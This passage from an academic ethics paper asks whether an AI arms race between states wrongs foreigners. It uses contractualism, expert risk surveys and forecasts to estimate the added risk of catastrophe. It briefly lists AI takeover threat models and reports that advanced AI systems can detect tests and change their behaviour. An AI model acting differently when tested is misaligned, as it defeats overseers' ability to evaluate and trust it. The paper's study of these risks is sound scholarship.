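The largest unit is the general practice of racing by every state that can. James (2015), in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk*, argues that people can together create a risk, such as that of financial collapse or ecological disaster, that is unjust even if no harm follows and nobody in particular is to blame. He thinks they then have responsibilities of "Collective Due Care", which arguably rule out deciding by total costs and benefits alone. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) describes systemic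 risks as the product of many connected actions, none wrong by itself and each contributing negligibly to the danger. It reads James as holding that fairness requires reasonably available precautions that give every person at risk a favourable balance of expectations.

A race fails that condition for any foreigner who bears the danger without sharing the benefits, unless no reasonable precaution could improve her position. But unlike in a financial system with millions of participants, there may well be someone in particular to blame in a race between great powers, because each power contributes a large part of the danger and can see what it is doing. If two states each took a hundred steps that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, they would together expose her to a risk of about 2 percent. Each state would be responsible for its own programme and for trying to agree on limits with the other.

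## How large the risk is, and whose estimate counts

The 1 in 10,000 risk in the running case is invented, and many people who work on AI would think it far too low. If they are right, the foreigner may be able to reject the race without adding anyone else's complaint to hers. But most published estimates give the total chance that AI causes a catastrophe, whereas her complaint depends on how much the race adds to that chance.

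### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

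AI Impacts published the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The median had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave it at least a 25 percent chance.

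Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. The survey team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its question. The framing matters here too, because permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. Suppose half of a 10 percent estimate is for death and half for disempowerment, and disempowerment is as bad as domination in the running case. The total danger to a foreigner is then equivalent to a 6 percent chance of death.

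*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, addresses a narrower question. A panel surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10 percent of the people alive to die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

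Other experts give higher or lower estimates for different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so the foreigner can learn little from their answers about her chance of dying.

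Some people who build AI are much more worried than the median researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

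Estimates of the risk are personal judgments, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10 percent risk within a decade a reasonable estimate but also says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

### From the total risk to the added risk

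If the total risk is 5 percent and racing accounts for one fiftieth of it, *r* is already 1 in 1,000. At that level the foreigner's complaint equals the citizen's on the ex ante view. The next table shows what share of the total risk would have to come from racing for *r* to reach 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

| Total risk | Share from racing if *r* is 1 in 10,000 | Share from racing if *r* is 1 in 1,000 |
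|---|---|---|
| 0.12 percent | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| 2 percent | 1/200 | 1/20 |
| 5 percent | 1/500 | 1/50 |
| 10 percent | 1/1,000 | 1/100 |
| 20 percent | 1/2,000 | 1/200 |

The first and last rows use figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. For *r* to reach 1 in 1,000, racing would have to cause only a two-hundredth of the danger by the worried group's estimate, but most of it by the sceptics' estimate.

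A high total doesn't prove that *r* is high. Suppose a researcher tells a survey that the total risk is 10 percent, and she is 90 percent sure that states will race. She might believe that the risk is 10.5 percent if they race and 5.5 percent if they don't, which makes *r* 5 percentage points. She might instead believe that it is 10 percent either way, so that *r* is zero. Or she might put it at 9.9 percent with a race and 10.9 percent without one, in which case racing makes everyone safer.

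Williams's estimate is a little closer to what we need, because it assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. But we also need his estimate of the risk if somebody did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered both slow and rapid progress, and its median forecast of catastrophe for 2100 was 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress. If one state's decision to race makes the rapid scenario 1 percentage point more likely and the slow one correspondingly less likely, it raises the chance of a catastrophe by 8 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *r* is 8 in 10,000. If it would kill only a tenth of humanity, and foreigners were no more likely than others to be among the dead, *r* is 0.8 in 10,000. A shift of 5 percentage points would put *r* between 4 and 40 in 10,000, depending on the death toll.

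This is probably the best available starting point for estimating *r*, but it depends on a guess about how much one state can change the pace of progress. It also assumes that faster progress causes the whole difference in risk between the two scenarios. Progress might be rapid because powerful AI is easy to build, which could be dangerous however careful states are. Some of the 8 points may therefore reflect the technology itself rather than the pace of development. However, forecasters told the institute that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, which is what critics of a race fear.

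### How a race could make AI more dangerous

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could make losing control of AI more likely. It would divert money and researchers from safety work, make the United States and China less willing to share safety findings, and encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. Developers who honestly disagree about what is safe also face a *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious one decides for everyone. If five developers each have a one in five chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

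Rendall and his colleagues also fear that a race could lead to war by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions or to attack before a rival gains an advantage. The running case includes only deaths from an AI catastrophe, so any added risk of dying in such a war would give the foreigner a stronger complaint than *r* alone.

These mechanisms are plausible, but direct evidence about how people behave in an AI race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved her one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied risked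 a setback, and the risk was higher the more often she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on her group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when her opponent had just chosen it.

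The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result barely reached statistical significance in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and missed it in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so the results should be replicated before we rely on them.

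Even if the results hold up, we can't use them to estimate the size of *r*. Every pair was in a race, so there was no comparison group of developers working without a rival. Players who chose Unsafe put only themselves at risk, so we can't tell how they would have treated bystanders. The experiment does suggest that one side's carelessness can spread to the other. If a state can foresee that racing will make its rival less careful, the extra danger from the rival belongs in that state's own *r*.

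### When a leader might make the world safer

Some people think a race could reduce the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced American policy circles, argued that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. He argued that the lead would also let the country negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

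Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a second argument for speed before criticising the race. Research on controlling AI may depend on advanced AI, because results from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones and capable systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow the research meant to make it safe.

If a careful leader would reduce the total risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, *r* is −1 in 1,000. But the state also has to be likely to use its lead in this way. If there is a 40 percent chance that it will, cutting the risk by 20 in 10,000, and a 60 percent chance that it will keep racing and add 30 in 10,000, then *r* is

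0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 in 10,000

So even if we don't know whether racing will increase or decrease the danger, *r* can still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

There is some reason to doubt that whoever leads the AI race would use that lead to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI once planned to build an AI that could do safety research, but disbanded the team working on it in 2024. The company had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had promised. Rendall and his colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also ask how the United States could build such a lead without provoking China to attack first.

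Better control of AI would also leave other dangers in place. Besides a hostile AI takeover, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four: people could use obedient AI to take over the world, states could start preventive wars, rapid disruption could make societies collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over power to AI little by little. If a race cut the risk of a hostile AI takeover by 10 in 10,000 but increased the combined risk from the other four by 20 in 10,000, *r* would still be 1 in 1,000. A defender of racing therefore has to show that racing makes people safer overall, not just that it helps safety research.

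### Chance and ignorance

Even if everyone agreed that *r* was 1 in 10,000, they could mean two different things by it. Before you toss a fair coin, there is an even chance of heads. Once the coin has landed under your hand, you would still bet on heads at even odds, but it is already heads or tails and you can't see which. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer calls the first kind of probability objective and the second epistemic.

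His own theory, *objective ex ante contractualism*, judges actions by people's prospects but discounts their complaints only for objective chance. In Dust, the complaint of the Californian with the genetic predisposition therefore counts in full, while in Wheel every Californian has only a tiny complaint.

Steuwer defends this difference by distinguishing *doomed* victims from *luckless* ones. He draws on John Broome's idea that someone who loses a lottery has less to complain about if she really could have won. We can truthfully tell the victim of the wheel, but not the Californian with the predisposition, that she had an excellent chance of surviving.

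He also thinks we should give less weight to agreement that people would give only out of ignorance. Frick's defence of the riskier vaccine relies on each child's guardian being willing to accept it. But if some children have a condition that makes the vaccine useless, a guardian who knew her child had it would refuse.

AI involves both kinds of probability. Before researchers train a system, much about it depends on choices they haven't made yet. After training, its tendencies are largely fixed, and our uncertainty about them is more like uncertainty about the coin under your hand. Other important facts may be fixed before training begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, and the racing state would succeed in building it with those methods, then it is already settled that the race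 would kill everyone.

Dust doesn't show that the state must leave the foreigner's complaint undiscounted because she might be doomed. In Dust the government knows that somebody is doomed, while a state that races knows only that either all the foreigners are doomed or none of them are. Treating the worst possibility as certain would be as unworkable as the undiscounted reading of the ex post view. Steuwer also believes that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, so the natural way to extend his view to the race is to weigh a doomed foreigner's complaint by how likely it is that she is doomed, which again reduces it to 1/10,000 of its full weight.

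That still leaves a difference in what the state could say to the people it had put in danger. If the AI had a fatal flaw, the state couldn't claim that each of them had a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of survival, because they had no chance. We might try to account for this difference by giving a doomed person's complaint twice the weight of a luckless person's. If only the AI danger depended on fixed facts, the break-even risk on the ex ante view would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But whether a rival will dominate the citizens may also depend on fixed facts, such as secret plans it has already made. If both dangers got double weight, the break-even risk would return to 1 in 1,000.

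Ignorance matters more when the state could reduce it. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that present methods have a hidden flaw, and that a race would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. The added risk is then 1 in 10,000 on average. If the flaw exists, the added risk is 100 in 10,000, so the race is bad even for the citizens, whose protection is worth only 20 in 10,000. If it doesn't exist, the foreigner has nothing to object to in the simple running case. Citizens and foreigners would agree in either case if they knew whether the flaw existed, so they are in conflict only because nobody knows.

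Suppose a reliable test could reveal the flaw, but the delay would reduce citizens' protection. Testing would spare both the foreigner and the citizens a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so she could insist on it as long as the delay reduced the citizens' protection by less than about an eleventh. A state that refused such a test couldn't defend itself by saying the danger was small on average, because it would be choosing to stay ignorant.

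Real tests are less reliable. Rendall and his colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. The state may therefore learn little from a reassuring result.

### Objections to the distinction

Steuwer argues that even if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, some risks are objective chances and don't come only from our ignorance. An event can be fixed at the level of particles but open at the level at which people act. You can choose to flip a coin, but you can't choose to flip it with exactly the force that makes it land heads. Facts about you and the coin at the level of action leave the result open, so the chance is real for moral purposes.

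This reply seems to work for coins, but it is harder to apply to AI. It isn't obvious whether an AI system's hidden goals belong to the level of people and coins or to a lower level that nobody can act on. Two people could agree on everything an AI might do and still disagree about whether its future victims were doomed or unlucky. It would be strange if the permissibility of the race depended on which of them was right.

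A second difficulty comes from a wartime story that Steuwer takes from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't confirm it. Bomber crews at an air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under a proposed alternative, half the crews would stay behind and the other half would fly with more bombs but too little fuel to return. This would have cut each man's risk of death from 75 percent to 50 percent, yet it was rejected. Steuwer thinks this was right, because the plan would doom the men who flew. He would object even if nobody knew which planes would crash.

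Before the selection, a pilot who wanted to live had good reason to prefer the new plan. Similarly, suppose a state could develop AI in one of two ways. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance of already containing a fatal flaw, and the other has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing fatally at random. The foreigner has good reason to prefer the first, which is less likely to kill her. If objective ex ante contractualism favours the second because it dooms nobody in advance, it favours doubling her risk of death. Steuwer's distinction therefore seems more useful for deciding what the state must investigate than for deciding how much risk it may impose.

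### Whose estimate should the state use?

The racing state might sincerely believe that *r* is 1 in 10,000 while foreigners believe it is 1 in 100, and expertise may not settle the dispute. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 1 percent. The experts knew more about the dangers, and the superforecasters had shown more skill at forecasting, but nobody has a record of predicting events like human extinction.

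If the state gives any serious credence to the foreigners' figure, it can't simply act on its own. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its own figure is right and a 10 percent chance that theirs is. Its estimate of *r* should then be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 in 10,000

which is just above 1 in 1,000. To stay below that threshold, the state must be more than about 91 percent sure that its own figure is the right one. It could get a lower answer by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which gives them equal weight but comes to only 10 in 10,000. An average of the usual kind with equal weights would be about 50 in 10,000. The choice between the two methods could decide whether the state may race, so it shouldn't choose after seeing which one gives the answer it wants.

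Under contractualism, states should handle disagreements about the size of the risk by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A principle that let each state act on its own sincere estimate would be easy to abuse, since a government that wants to race has an incentive to believe that racing is safe. Its rivals could rely on the same principle, so the most optimistic government would determine the danger to everyone. Foreigners have good reason to reject this principle even if every government is honest.

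But citizens could reject a principle that always used the highest estimate of the risk, because someone will always predict disaster and restraint may leave citizens open to domination. Neither a foreigner's fear nor a government's confidence is a sufficient reason by itself. Both sides need to support their figures with evidence that the other could assess.

A state may have better evidence than foreigners do, perhaps from secret tests of its own systems. If those tests show that *r* is low, it would be odd to make the state ignore them. But foreigners have no reason to trust results that nobody independent has seen. The state could let inspectors from other countries examine the evidence without publishing everything, so that foreigners wouldn't have to rely on its word about a risk to their lives.

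The racing state's estimate of the danger from its rival needs the same scrutiny. Rendall and his colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that "US-associated actors" created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the race. If racing reduced each citizen's chance of domination by only 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the break-even risk, at which the foreigner's complaint equals the citizen's, would fall to 1 in 10,000, the risk assumed in the running case.

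Foreigners have some reason to distrust a very low estimate, because people who build AI have warned them about its risks. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Later that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms told the council AI could be a risk to all.

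Such warnings concern the total danger, so they don't show that *r* is above 1 in 1,000. Company leaders may gain from making their products sound powerful, though telling governments that those products are dangerous invites regulation. Still, if the United States were the racing state, it could hardly call foreigners' fears groundless after the heads of its own leading AI companies had voiced similar fears at the United Nations. It would have to explain why those warnings were mistaken or why racing would add little to the danger.
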